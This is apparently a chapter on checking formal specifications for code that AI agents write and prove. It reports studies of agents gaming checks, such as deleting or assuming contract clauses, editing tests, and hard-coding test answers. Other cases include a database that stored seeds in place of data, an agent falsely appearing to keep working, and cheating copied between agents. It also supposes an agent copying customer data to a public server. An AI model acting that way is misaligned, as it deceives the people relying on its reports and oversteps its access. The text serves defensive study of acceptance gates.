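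An acceptance gate can save people's time by requiring their approval only when an update changes an approved clause. It should then show the reviewer the old and new clauses side by side, with an example that the two treat differently. For the sorting program, the three customer records would be enough.

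## How agents satisfy a specification without doing the job

A gate that asks people to approve only changed clauses relies on the clauses they approved earlier being strong enough. Suppose the sorting contract from the first section lacks its second condition, that the output has the same elements as the input. One clause is left, and this program satisfies it:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
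  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The program returns an empty list for every input. The clause compares pairs of positions in *b*, and an empty list has no pairs, so it satisfies the clause. Dafny accepts the program, and the proof is valid.

A partly repaired contract still accepts wrong outputs. If the output must also be as long as the input, [0,0,0] passes for [5,3,7]. If every number in the output must also occur in the input, [3,3,3] still passes. If every number in the input must occur in the output as well, the contract is correct for lists without repeats, but it accepts [3,3,5] for [5,5,3]. Only the original condition, which requires each number to occur equally often in the input and output, rules out this last error.

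**Specification gaming** means satisfying a specification or check as written without achieving its purpose. Researchers often call it reward hacking, especially when an agent is trying to raise a score.

*DafnyCert* (2026) describes a way to look for such gaps with Dafny itself. The method adds code that Dafny can verify only if the contract allows at most one output for each input. The full sorting contract meets this condition, but the weakened one does not, because for [5,3,7] it accepts both [3,5,7] and the empty list. The test can still pass a wrong contract, such as one that mistakenly calls for descending order with the same elements, because that also allows only one output. It can also fail a good contract, such as one for sorting customers by surname, which allows several outputs when customers share a surname.

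Even careful experts write weak specifications. According to *DafnyCert*, the specification of IronFleet, a verified distributed system, did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the program did so. An agent rewriting that program could lose this behaviour without breaking the proof.

### Four kinds of failure

An agent can pass a check without doing the job in four ways, and each needs a different defence:

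- *A weak contract met literally.* Someone else wrote the contract, and the agent's code satisfies it without doing what they wanted. The program that returns an empty list is an example.
- *A contract written to suit the code.* The agent writes a sorting function that drops repeats, then a contract that says only that the output is in order and contains the same numbers, without counting them.
- *A changed or assumed obligation.* The approved contract is right, but the agent deletes a clause or instructs the verifier to assume it.
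- *An unreported failure.* The agent cannot prove one of the clauses, leaves it unproved and reports that the task is finished.

An agent can do any of these things without intending to deceive. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns points for the dust it collects. The robot may tip dirt onto the floor and sweep it up again because this raises its score. Weak and tailored contracts need even less explanation, because less demanding statements are easier to prove.

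Assumptions can be part of honest work too. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) describes a linked list that researchers verified by hand while learning Verus. Their first version contained nine assumptions in place of proofs they had not yet written. Such a draft becomes a problem when someone presents it as a finished proof.

An agent may leave a failure out of its report by accident, but the omission still misleads the user. Intent matters for predicting what the agent might do next, but an acceptance gate cannot detect intent and needs the same checks whether or not the omission was deliberate.

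### *Verified but Vacuous*

"Verified" can mean very different things in reports about agent-written code. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three properties, which they call surfaces:

- *Surface A, acceptance:* the verifier accepts the program.
- *Surface B, binding:* at least one postcondition refers to a definition in the separate specification file.
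- *Surface C, fidelity:* the specification captures what the user wanted.

In one paper's example, a function should return the largest number in a list. If the specification file defines a condition called `MaxCorrect` but the function has no postcondition, the verifier may accept a program that violates `MaxCorrect`, because nothing requires the program to satisfy it. If the postcondition does refer to `MaxCorrect`, but `MaxCorrect` accepts any number that is not negative, a program that returns 0 for [5,3,7] passes verification and satisfies `MaxCorrect`, even though the correct answer is 7.

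In the first experiment, the researchers reproduced a 2025 system in which a model writes programs in Dafny and a compiler translates them into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three collections of short programming problems, with ten attempts at each problem.

| Collection | Attempts the verifier accepted | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs with a postcondition bound to the specification |
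|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

Without a postcondition, Dafny still proves some properties, such as that the program finishes, but not that the answer is right. On HumanEval, the verifier accepted 1,625 of 1,640 attempts, but only 1,270 passed a strict set of tests. At least 355 of the accepted programs (22%) therefore failed those tests.

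The prompt partly explains the low binding rate. Its example, which the researchers copied from the original system, had no postcondition and instead listed expected results. Dafny assumes these during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The model mostly followed this pattern. Vempaty and colleagues did not test how much of the gap came from the prompt rather than the model, so the 1.9% is weak evidence about what Opus 4.7 would write if asked for a full contract.

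They also warn that a missing reference does not prove that a specification is vacuous. A postcondition such as `r == 2*x`, written directly in the function, can express exactly what the user wants and still fail the binding check. A named condition that is always true would pass the check.

The second experiment used the researchers' own system, VCG, which rejects any component that fails the binding check. VCG writes Dafny and translates it into Rust. Every program in this experiment had therefore passed A and B, and hidden tests served as an indication of C:

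| Collection | Attempts | Fully verified programs | Verified programs that failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| Part of VeriContest | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

A failed test does not show that the specification was wrong, because the translator, the test program or the expected answer could be at fault. Passing the tests did not guarantee a good specification either. When the researchers applied stricter checks to the 1,316 VeriContest programs that had passed, including running each postcondition on right and wrong outputs, only 535 met them. Correct code often came with a specification that would not have protected it against a later mistake.

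The binding check catches missing postconditions, which seem to be common when nobody looks for them. In an early audit of VCG, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed the check. It takes less than 10 milliseconds per component, so a team has little reason to leave it out. Vempaty and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a verification rate also report a result for B or C, preferably both.

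### Assuming what the proof should show

Verifiers let programmers declare a statement true without proving it. This is useful for a library that nobody can verify, or for a proof that is still in progress. But an agent can also use it to avoid proving that its own code is correct. For the sorting function, the agent could return an empty list and then declare that this list has the same elements as the input. The verifier would treat that false statement as true and report no errors.

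*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes adding assumptions as a common way for models to cheat when writing Verus proofs. In one example, the model assumed the entire postcondition just before the function returned. *TLA-Verus* (2026) counts a proof only if it passes two further checks. The first confirms that the task is unchanged, and the second rejects any assumption that was not in the original task.

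An assumption can also be part of the statement itself, where a search for added assumptions won't find it. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a study of models that translate mathematics into Lean. The input was the deliberately false claim that if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> is 9 times 3<sup>*x*</sup>. The model's translation required *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, so the condition is never true and the false claim becomes provable. The unusable contract that Nair and colleagues built had much the same flaw in its precondition.

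The change can be less drastic. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) describes a comparison between a written OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid motion and its Lean version. In one place the Lean version needed a stronger assumption, so it established a weaker result. The researchers who compared them concluded only that Lean had not checked the written argument at that point, not that the written proof was wrong.

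### A database that stopped storing data

In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. After about 12 rounds without progress, one program suddenly became about six times faster while still passing every correctness test. The gain surprised a human reviewer, who read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads values.

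The values came from a standard benchmark, which computes each one from its key and a small number called a seed. The agent's program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value at every read. An example specification from the project describes 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 gigabytes, with a memory budget of 8 gigabytes. The seeds would take up only 4 gigabytes, so the program could keep them all in memory. The program would be useless to a customer, whose data cannot be recalculated from a seed.

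Krentsel and colleagues attribute the failure to two gaps, and argue that a proof doesn't close either of them. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down. In this case, nobody had written that the database must keep whatever values users supply. The model gap is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those in real use. In this case, the test values were predictable.

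That is true of a proof that assumes the benchmark's values. But the example specification also requires a read to return the last value written. An attempt to prove this for every possible value would have failed and exposed the shortcut. So this case supports using general contracts instead of tests on fixed data, as long as somebody checks what the proof assumes about the inputs.

Another program in the project found data quickly only because the keys in the test were closely packed whole numbers. With most real keys, it would have returned wrong data without warning. Liu and colleagues point out that if users' keys really are closely packed whole numbers, the team should say so in the specification, which would make the same code a legitimate optimisation.

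Some failures gave the agent no advantage. One specification set a memory budget of 8 gigabytes, and the agent's first working program used all of it while idle. It ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the test starting. The human author had assumed any reasonable program would leave some memory free. Once the specification required spare memory, the same agent left about 15% free.

The project also produced an unreported failure. In a 50-round run, the agent stopped trying to improve the program at round 22 but kept submitting results as if it were still trying. It wrote in its reasoning log that every substantial change so far had made things worse, failed a test or run out of time. A later run with an improved prompt produced a better design. Someone who looked only at the number of completed rounds would have concluded that the agent had searched thoroughly.

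### How often agents exploit tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written description. It told agents to follow the description and to stop if a test was wrong, so an agent could pass only by disobeying. GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from real software projects when one expected result was wrong, but only 2.9% of self-contained contest problems. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that detected them.

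Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on contest problems. When two tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under one loose instruction and in 1% under the strictest. On the larger tasks, stricter wording reduced its rate only from 66% to 54%. Real projects are more like the larger tasks, so a carefully worded prompt is a weak safeguard for them.

Those models are now old, and a task with no honest solution is an extreme case. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests whether agents take shortcuts when an honest solution exists. Zhao and colleagues also used 30 solvable tasks, ranging from a program that reads JSON files to an operating-system kernel. Agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping results separately, and a hidden test might require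 both in one query.

Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the difference between visible and hidden test scores grew with program size. Among the worst tenth of runs, it rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues count the whole difference as reward hacking, which seems too broad, because a badly designed program can fail the hidden tests even if the agent made no attempt to exploit the visible ones. There is little doubt about other cases, such as when one agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of the test inputs and their expected outputs.

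It is less clear whether better models cheat less. In that study, stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores. But *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), an audit of five benchmarks, found that confirmed violations generally became more common with successive models, up to the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Both findings can be right, because a stronger model writes better software, which reduces honest failures, but may also be better at finding shortcuts. The audit presents its rates as a description of what happened on those benchmarks, since they also depend on how many opportunities to cheat each task offers.

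### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents often work in teams and read each other's code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. The agents received contest problems from *ImpossibleBench* in which one expected result was wrong. Their instructions forbade code that recognised the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

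Most experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' code, which the system labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they were told in writing that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, compared with four of 68 that were not told this.

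Rejecting a cheat was not enough to stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, and that they learn from the code itself how to pass a test that every honest program fails. The results support both explanations, because agents copied accepted cheats more often but also copied many rejected ones.

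The timing of a warning also mattered. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already listed it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing had a label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting each task with a new agent may help if it cannot see the earlier cheats.

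Results also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in every one. The experiments covered only programming problems with one wrong test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so the rates may differ in ordinary projects. Nobody has run the same experiment with contracts and proofs.

### Defences at the acceptance gate

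Changed obligations are the easiest failure to prevent, because the gate can stop the agent from editing the contract. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test agents on 43 software projects in Lean. An agent may write only in marked places. The grader copies the text from those places into a fresh copy of the project and checks every proof again, so edits elsewhere have no effect and the agent's report of success does not count. The definitions used in the contract need the same protection, since changing what "sorted" means can remove a requirement as effectively as deleting its clause. These protections do not correct weaknesses in the original contract.

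The gate should also list every assumption behind a proof and reject any that nobody has approved. The grader in *Vero* allows only certain axioms and looks for added definitions that make a proof trivial or let the program that runs differ from the one in the proof. Stricter rules of this kind lowered Claude Code's score in the Lean test described in the previous section. But a list of axioms doesn't reveal an impossible condition within the statement, as in the example with 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5. The gate can catch many such conditions by requiring at least one realistic input that satisfies the precondition.

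The natural defence against contracts that fit the code too closely is to have them written by a separate author who has not seen the code, much as aviation rules call for independent checking. A second model is cheaper than a person, but Krentsel and colleagues warn that extra reviewers working from the same incomplete requirements may overlook the same omission. Plausible excuses can also mislead a model reviewer. In one case from Zhong and colleagues, an agent justified code that contradicted its task as "backward compatibility", and the model checking for cheating accepted this explanation. Such checkers caught 86–89% of cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on the larger tasks.

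Hidden tests help with both weak and tailored contracts because they do not depend on the contract's contents. When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. A team can avoid much of this loss by giving the agent one set of tests to work with and keeping another for the gate. For the database, Liu and colleagues recommend using unpredictable values and restarting the program to test whether the data survives.

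Hidden tests become less useful each time the agent learns why it failed. After enough attempts, it can fit its code to them as easily as to visible ones. The gate should therefore return little detail about failures, and the team should replace the tests from time to time. In a shared project, Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, so that other agents don't copy a successful cheat. Keeping rejected cheats out of the shared record would also make sense, though nobody has tested whether this stops them from spreading.

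An agent also needs a permitted way to say that it cannot meet a specification. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the larger tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and OpenAI o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The option made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1. The agents in Vaid's experiments had a similar option, but most of those that saw an accepted cheat still copied it.

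With formal specifications, an agent can go further and prove that a specification is impossible. Suppose that someone writes a sorting contract that requires the output to be in order and also identical to the input. For [5,3,7] no such output exists, and this one example is enough to show that no program can satisfy the contract. In *Vero*, each specification *S* is a statement about an arbitrary implementation *p*, so an agent can prove in Lean that a set of specifications is impossible:

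```
∀ p, ¬( S₁(p) ∧ S₂(p) ∧ … ∧ Sₙ(p) )
```

An agent can submit a Lean proof that no implementation meets all the specifications together. Lean checks the proof, so nobody has to take the agent's word for it. While building the benchmark, Ye and colleagues used such proofs, and proofs that a reference program was wrong, to find several errors that human reviewers had missed.

An agent is unlikely to report that a contract is too weak, because a weak contract makes its task easier. People have to find weak contracts themselves, using examples and the other methods for checking specifications. The gate can still catch unreported proof failures if it counts the obligations itself. The benchmark has 2,705 specifications, and a project counts as solved only when all its specifications are proved, because any unproved specification could conceal a bug. The best agent solved 27 of the 43 projects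 completely. For the other 16, a gate should show the reviewer which clauses remain unproved, regardless of the agent's summary.

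## What a proof does not cover

An acceptance gate can list the clauses that an agent failed to prove, but not the requirements that nobody wrote as clauses. Much of a program's behaviour may remain unchecked even when every proof succeeds. Sometimes adding one more clause fixes this. Other properties need a different kind of proof, a test or a person's judgement, depending on why the proof left them out.

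### Behaviour that the contract leaves open

The sorting contract from the first section limits only the list that the function returns. This version satisfies it:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
{
  print a;
  b := SelectionSort(a);
}
```

Here `SelectionSort` is a verified function with the same contract. By default, Dafny lets any method print, so `SelectionSort` could print the list it sorts. If the list contains salaries, they may end up in a log that many employees can read. A stricter setting requires any method that prints to declare it.

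Dafny checks a few things without a clause in the contract, including that the function finishes and that it changes no existing object in memory unless the contract lists that object. It doesn't check how long the function takes or how much memory it needs.

Verdi, a verified program that keeps copies of a service's data on several servers, crashed because it ran out of memory. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) traced the crash to a function that lists the updates a returning server has missed. The function calls itself once for each update, and each call uses part of a limited area of memory called the stack. When a server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the leading server ran out of stack. The function came from verified code, but the proof covered its result and not the memory needed to calculate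 it.

People can specify such limits if they think of them. IronFleet's developers proved that its messages always fit in a network packet, and Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe an analysis that gives an upper bound on the running time of the compiled seL4 kernel. Nobody can write a clause against every unwanted side effect, such as printing or sending data, so it is safer for the contract to list the permitted effects and forbid all others. If the verifier can't express this, a team can run the function without network access.

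### Secrets and the refinement paradox

Secrecy is harder, because an ordinary contract cannot express it. Suppose a program holds a secret bit *h*, and its specification allows two outputs:

```
ensures r == 0 || r == 1
```

Suppose a specification allows a program to set its output *r* to either 0 or 1, whatever the value of a secret bit *h*. An observer who knows only the specification and sees a 1 cannot tell what the secret is. An agent then implements the specification with `r := h`. The verifier accepts the code because its output is always 0 or 1. The code is also a valid refinement, meaning that it does only what the specification allows. But anyone who knows the code and sees the output now knows the secret. Researchers call this the refinement paradox, which the computer scientist Jeremy Jacob described in the 1980s.

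A stricter condition on each run would not solve the problem. A harmless program that picks its output at random will sometimes output 0 when the secret *h* is 0 and 1 when *h* is 1. The leaking program has only those runs, so it meets any condition on individual runs that the harmless program meets. Detecting the leak requires comparing runs with different values of *h*.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, worked out the general theory. An ordinary property *P* is a set of acceptable runs, and a system whose runs form the set *T* satisfies it if *T* ⊆ *P*. Refinement in its simplest form only removes runs, so the result still satisfies *P*. A **hyperproperty** *H* is a set of acceptable systems, each of which is a set of runs, and *T* satisfies it if *T* ∈ *H*. Removing runs from an acceptable system can produce an unacceptable one. With each run written as (*h*, *r*),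 the example looks like this:

```
specification:  T  = { (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) }   acceptable
code:           T′ = { (0,0), (1,1) }                 T′ ⊆ T, but not acceptable
```

Like secrecy, a limit on the mean response time over all runs is a hyperproperty, since one slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

Refinement is safe for a hyperproperty exactly when removing runs from an acceptable system always leaves an acceptable one. One definition of secrecy has this feature: if two runs start with the same public data, they must look the same to an observer, whatever the secrets are. A verifier can check a basic form of this with its usual methods by treating two copies of the program as one larger program:

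```
{ public inputs equal }   P ; P′   { public outputs equal }
```

*P*′ is a copy of *P* with renamed variables, and its secret may differ from that of *P*. The proof fails for `r := h`, because the secrets 0 and 1 give different outputs, and succeeds for `r := 0`. The proof also fails for the harmless program that picks at random, because two runs can differ by chance. A team that wants this guarantee therefore has to remove any choice in the specification whose outcome an observer could see.

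Checking some requirements takes more than two copies of the program. If a system splits a secret into *k* shares and must never reveal all of them, even across separate runs, it may take *k* runs to show a violation. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) extends temporal logic for model checking so that one formula can refer to several runs, and a prototype can check some of these formulas.

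Another solution is to change the definition of refinement. Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* tracks the set of values the secret could still have, given what an observer has seen. If the secret is 0, 1, 2 or 3 and the program reveals that it is odd, this set shrinks to {1, 3}. Overwriting the output afterwards does not help, because the observer has already seen it. A refinement may not reveal more to the observer than the specification does, which rules out `r := h`. *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (Kammüller, 2024) extends Morgan's solution from sequential programs to infrastructures with several actors and policies.

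These ideas work on real software. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved that the seL4 kernel's 8,830 lines of C keep information from passing between separate partitions of a computer unless the configured policy allows it. They assumed that every program running on the kernel was malicious and that the attacker knew all the code. Their definition of secrecy is preserved by refinement, so they could prove it for the kernel's abstract specification and carry the result over to the C code, which they estimate cut the effort about tenfold. The work exposed no leak that required a code change, but it identified operations that the partitions must not share, such as some deletions of access rights.

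The proof does not cover precise timing. A program can delay the next program's start by asking the kernel for a service just before its own turn ends. By choosing whether to cause this delay, it can send data to the next program one bit at a time. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that the result holds only for the channels in the hardware model, and that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute".

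### Bugs next to verified code

Verdi's stack overflow was one of 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in three verified distributed systems:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed protocols | 0 | |
| Specifications | 2 | An assertion repeated a condition that was already true, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A signal from the operating system could lead the tool to accept incorrect programs |
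| Code connecting the verified part to its surroundings | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely stored the new one |

The researchers spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right, and found none. They also reviewed known bugs in mature systems without proofs and found that many were protocol errors. This is good evidence that the proofs worked, although the three verified systems were research prototypes.

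Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the network or the disk. Verdi's developers, for example, assumed that one read from the network would return a client's whole request. When the operating system returned only part of it, the server crashed. Verdi also separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not distinguish them from spaces and line breaks in a client's data, so a client could hide extra commands inside a value.

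The study also demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification described in the previous section. The researchers changed seven lines to switch off the removal of duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. Users might well have expected duplicate removal to be guaranteed, but IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not consider this guarantee part of the property they had set out to prove.

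The components with these bugs usually had only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted base, so they are a good target for tests. The researchers built a toolkit that duplicates network packets, interrupts disk writes and simulates system errors, among other checks. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a researcher's test of the compression library that agents wrote and verified in Lean. The researcher removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then asked it to look for bugs. Claude ran more than 105 million fuzz tests in about 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside it.

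One bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store an array of *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24 bytes. A 156-byte ZIP file could have a stated compressed size of 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes. Adding 24 to this number overflows a 64-bit integer, so the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime reserved about 23 bytes and then read file data past the end of that space. Lean (2026) lists a fix in version 4.29.1 that also turns similar overflows into crashes.

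The other bug was in the library's ZIP file reader, which had no theorems. The reader did not check the size given in the file, so a false size could make it run out of memory and crash.

Both bugs are compatible with the library's main theorem, which is that decompression reverses compression. The theorem covers only data that the library compressed itself, which excludes malicious ZIP files. But someone who read only that the library was "verified" might have used it to open files from strangers. A label on a proof should therefore name the theorem and the components it covers.

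The boundary between verified and unverified code matters more with agents, because they can often choose where to draw it. An agent that struggles to prove a file reader correct can move it outside the verified part and still report that every theorem passed. The gate should list all unverified code that handles outside input and require someone to approve any addition to the list.

### Sensors, users and other systems

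A proof about software in use has the form "if these assumptions hold, the program meets its specification". For a login function, one assumption might be that only the account's owner knows the password. If the owner shares it, the function can work perfectly and still admit the wrong person. Alstom was worried about errors of this kind with its zone controller, and such errors contributed to the 737 MAX accidents.

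A proof also depends on assumptions about other software. Tolmach and Klaus list some of the decisions behind a proof about a queue that several tasks share: whether a request for memory can fail, whether code that the queue calls can start another operation on the same queue before the first has finished, and which steps are atomic. If these decisions do not match the real system, the proof may be valid but useless.

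Agents can model other systems incorrectly. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to model how etcd, a widely used distributed database, implements the Raft protocol. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to etcd's implementation. Across leading models, specifications scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real code. A proof that relies on such a specification may therefore not apply to the real system.

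### Qualities without an agreed definition

Matsakis gives the example of a rule that every relevant form must show a warning prominently. A team can formalise parts of this, such as a minimum text size and contrast. But a large, clear warning at the bottom of a long page would pass these checks even though most users might never see it.

Fairness has several precise definitions that conflict. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 people in one group and 40 in the other would repay it. A program that approves exactly the people who would repay makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies a definition based on equal error rates, but it fails one based on equal approval rates because it approves 60 people in one group and 40 in the other. To equalize approval rates, the program would have to refuse some people who would repay or accept some who would not. An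 agent could prove either property of a suitable program, but people have to choose which one they want.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless that property holds for all programs or for none. People sometimes cite the theorem as a reason to doubt that anyone can verify software at all.

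The reason is easy to see for sorting. Suppose a tool could always decide whether a program sorts every list correctly. For any program *M* and input *x*, someone could then write this program:

```
Q(list):
    run M on x
    return the sorted list
```

*Q* sorts correctly exactly when *M* finishes on *x*. The tool could therefore decide whether any given program finishes on a given input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

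The theorem still allows a proof that a particular program sorts correctly, like the one in the first section. Verifiers avoid the problem because they don't have to decide every case. They can reject a correct program that comes without an adequate proof, or stop when time runs out. The agent can then add an invariant or write a simpler program that is easier to prove correct.

Some true properties of programs also cannot be proved within a given proof system. For example, a program might search for a contradiction in a proof system and stop if it finds one. If the system is consistent, the program runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that the program never stops. Such programs rarely matter in practice, and the missing requirements and false assumptions described above cause far more trouble.

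### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance from software to the effects of AI systems on the world. The approach combines a mathematical model of how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that uses the model to check the AI against the specification. One proposed use is to keep the risk that a DNA synthesis machine produces something harmful below a set limit.

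*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that its landing software would not fail because of internal bugs, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. The paper cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software.

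Dickson argues that a proof about DNA would require predicting what a new virus does to a human body. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed for such a prediction is also missing. Google researchers needed years to map about a millionth of a human brain.

Two of the respondents argue that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than the original one. A commenter on Dickson's essay points out that one proposal was for machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which does not require simulating a body. Martinez Suñe adds that a safety specification can allow a small probability of harm, so the approach does not require a zero failure rate.

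Ammann's *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be useful without being exact. For example, it may be enough to know that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, without predicting its value. While the system runs, a monitor can compare new data with the model and switch to a simpler, more cautious controller if the two don't match. Ammann, who co-wrote Dalrymple's paper, considers the approach worth serious investment but does not claim it is sure to succeed.

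The disagreement is mainly about whether anyone can find limits that are both true and useful. Finding such limits seems realistic for a temperature and much less so for people. A commenter on Ammann's essay asks how anyone could build such a model of human psychology. A model broad enough to cover every possible reaction might rule out almost everything an AI could say. Even Ammann's example of a useful simplification, a table-tennis robot trained in simulation, has no proven limit on its error.

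Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, called the proposal "vaporware" in a comment on Ammann's essay and asked for a demonstration. Hatfield-Dodds also argued there that monitoring would be pointless with a real guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor can detect when some of them fail. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

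Agents have made proofs much easier to produce since 2024, but this does little to answer Dickson's main objection, which is about the model of the world. Verified software avoids much of that problem because a program is already a set of symbols with exact rules.

### What the agent does while it works

A proof about a program does not limit what the agent does while writing it. The agent may have a network connection, permission to run commands and credentials for company services. It could copy the customer database to a public server to get realistic test data for a login function, and the verifier would still accept the function if the code met its specification.

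Controlling an agent's conduct means checking its actions as they happen. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after it has read from a file. A monitor can enforce this rule by recording whether the system has read a file. Coding agents have to read files and download packages, so they need a narrower rule. A team might block messages to unapproved addresses after the agent has opened customer data.

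A monitor that judges each action separately could miss a violation of a rule about the order of actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, found that the guarantees of current monitors cover only single steps or short sequences. The review found no system that gives a formal guarantee for a whole task.

Blocking unsafe actions can also leave agents getting little useful work done. In one study of agents that used software tools to carry out transactions, a check blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. This single study did not cover coding, and the reviewers who included it give most of their main findings the lowest certainty rating.

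Until monitors improve, limiting what the agent can reach is more reliable than monitoring it. The agent can work on a separate machine with invented customer data, access only to approved network addresses, and credentials that expire when the task ends. The access rules for that machine are short and stable, so a team can specify and check them as carefully as the product's own access rules.

### Evidence for the rest

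Teams can handle the unproved requirements by recording what kind of evidence supports each one. PDD Kit's receipt already labels results in this way. For a feature that lets users reset a forgotten password, the record might look like this:

| Requirement | Evidence | What the evidence leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A reset link works only once | Proof | Errors in the database that stores used links |
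| The page does not reveal whether an email address has an account | Proof comparing two runs | Differences in response time |
| The page responds within one second | Load test | Traffic heavier than in the test |
| The email arrives | Monitoring of delivery failures | Messages that go to a spam folder |
| The security warning is prominent | Evidence file and a designer's review | Users who behave differently from what the designer expects |

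Matsakis's evidence files, in which an agent records its reasons and the material behind them, are meant for requirements like the last one. In a small project called Habeas Codicem, Matsakis writes the requirements into a program's documentation. The evidence file must include any function that someone has marked as implementing a requirement and any test linked to that requirement.

For the warning, the file might list the page's layout and a screenshot. If a developer later moves the warning, the gate fails until an agent looks at the page again. Rereading old explanations is also useful when nothing has changed, since a newer model may find something an earlier one missed.

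The method takes little effort, and Matsakis expects agents to do a better job when they have to address each requirement explicitly. Nobody has measured whether they do, and an agent that overlooked a problem can write a convincing explanation of why there isn't one. A designer should therefore look at the page itself, at least for important warnings.

The labels also need protection. An agent that cannot prove that a reset link works only once could relabel the requirement as "tested" and write a few tests that pass. The gate should treat any move to weaker evidence as a change to the specification and require a person's approval.

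## Whether checking specifications catches more than code review or testing

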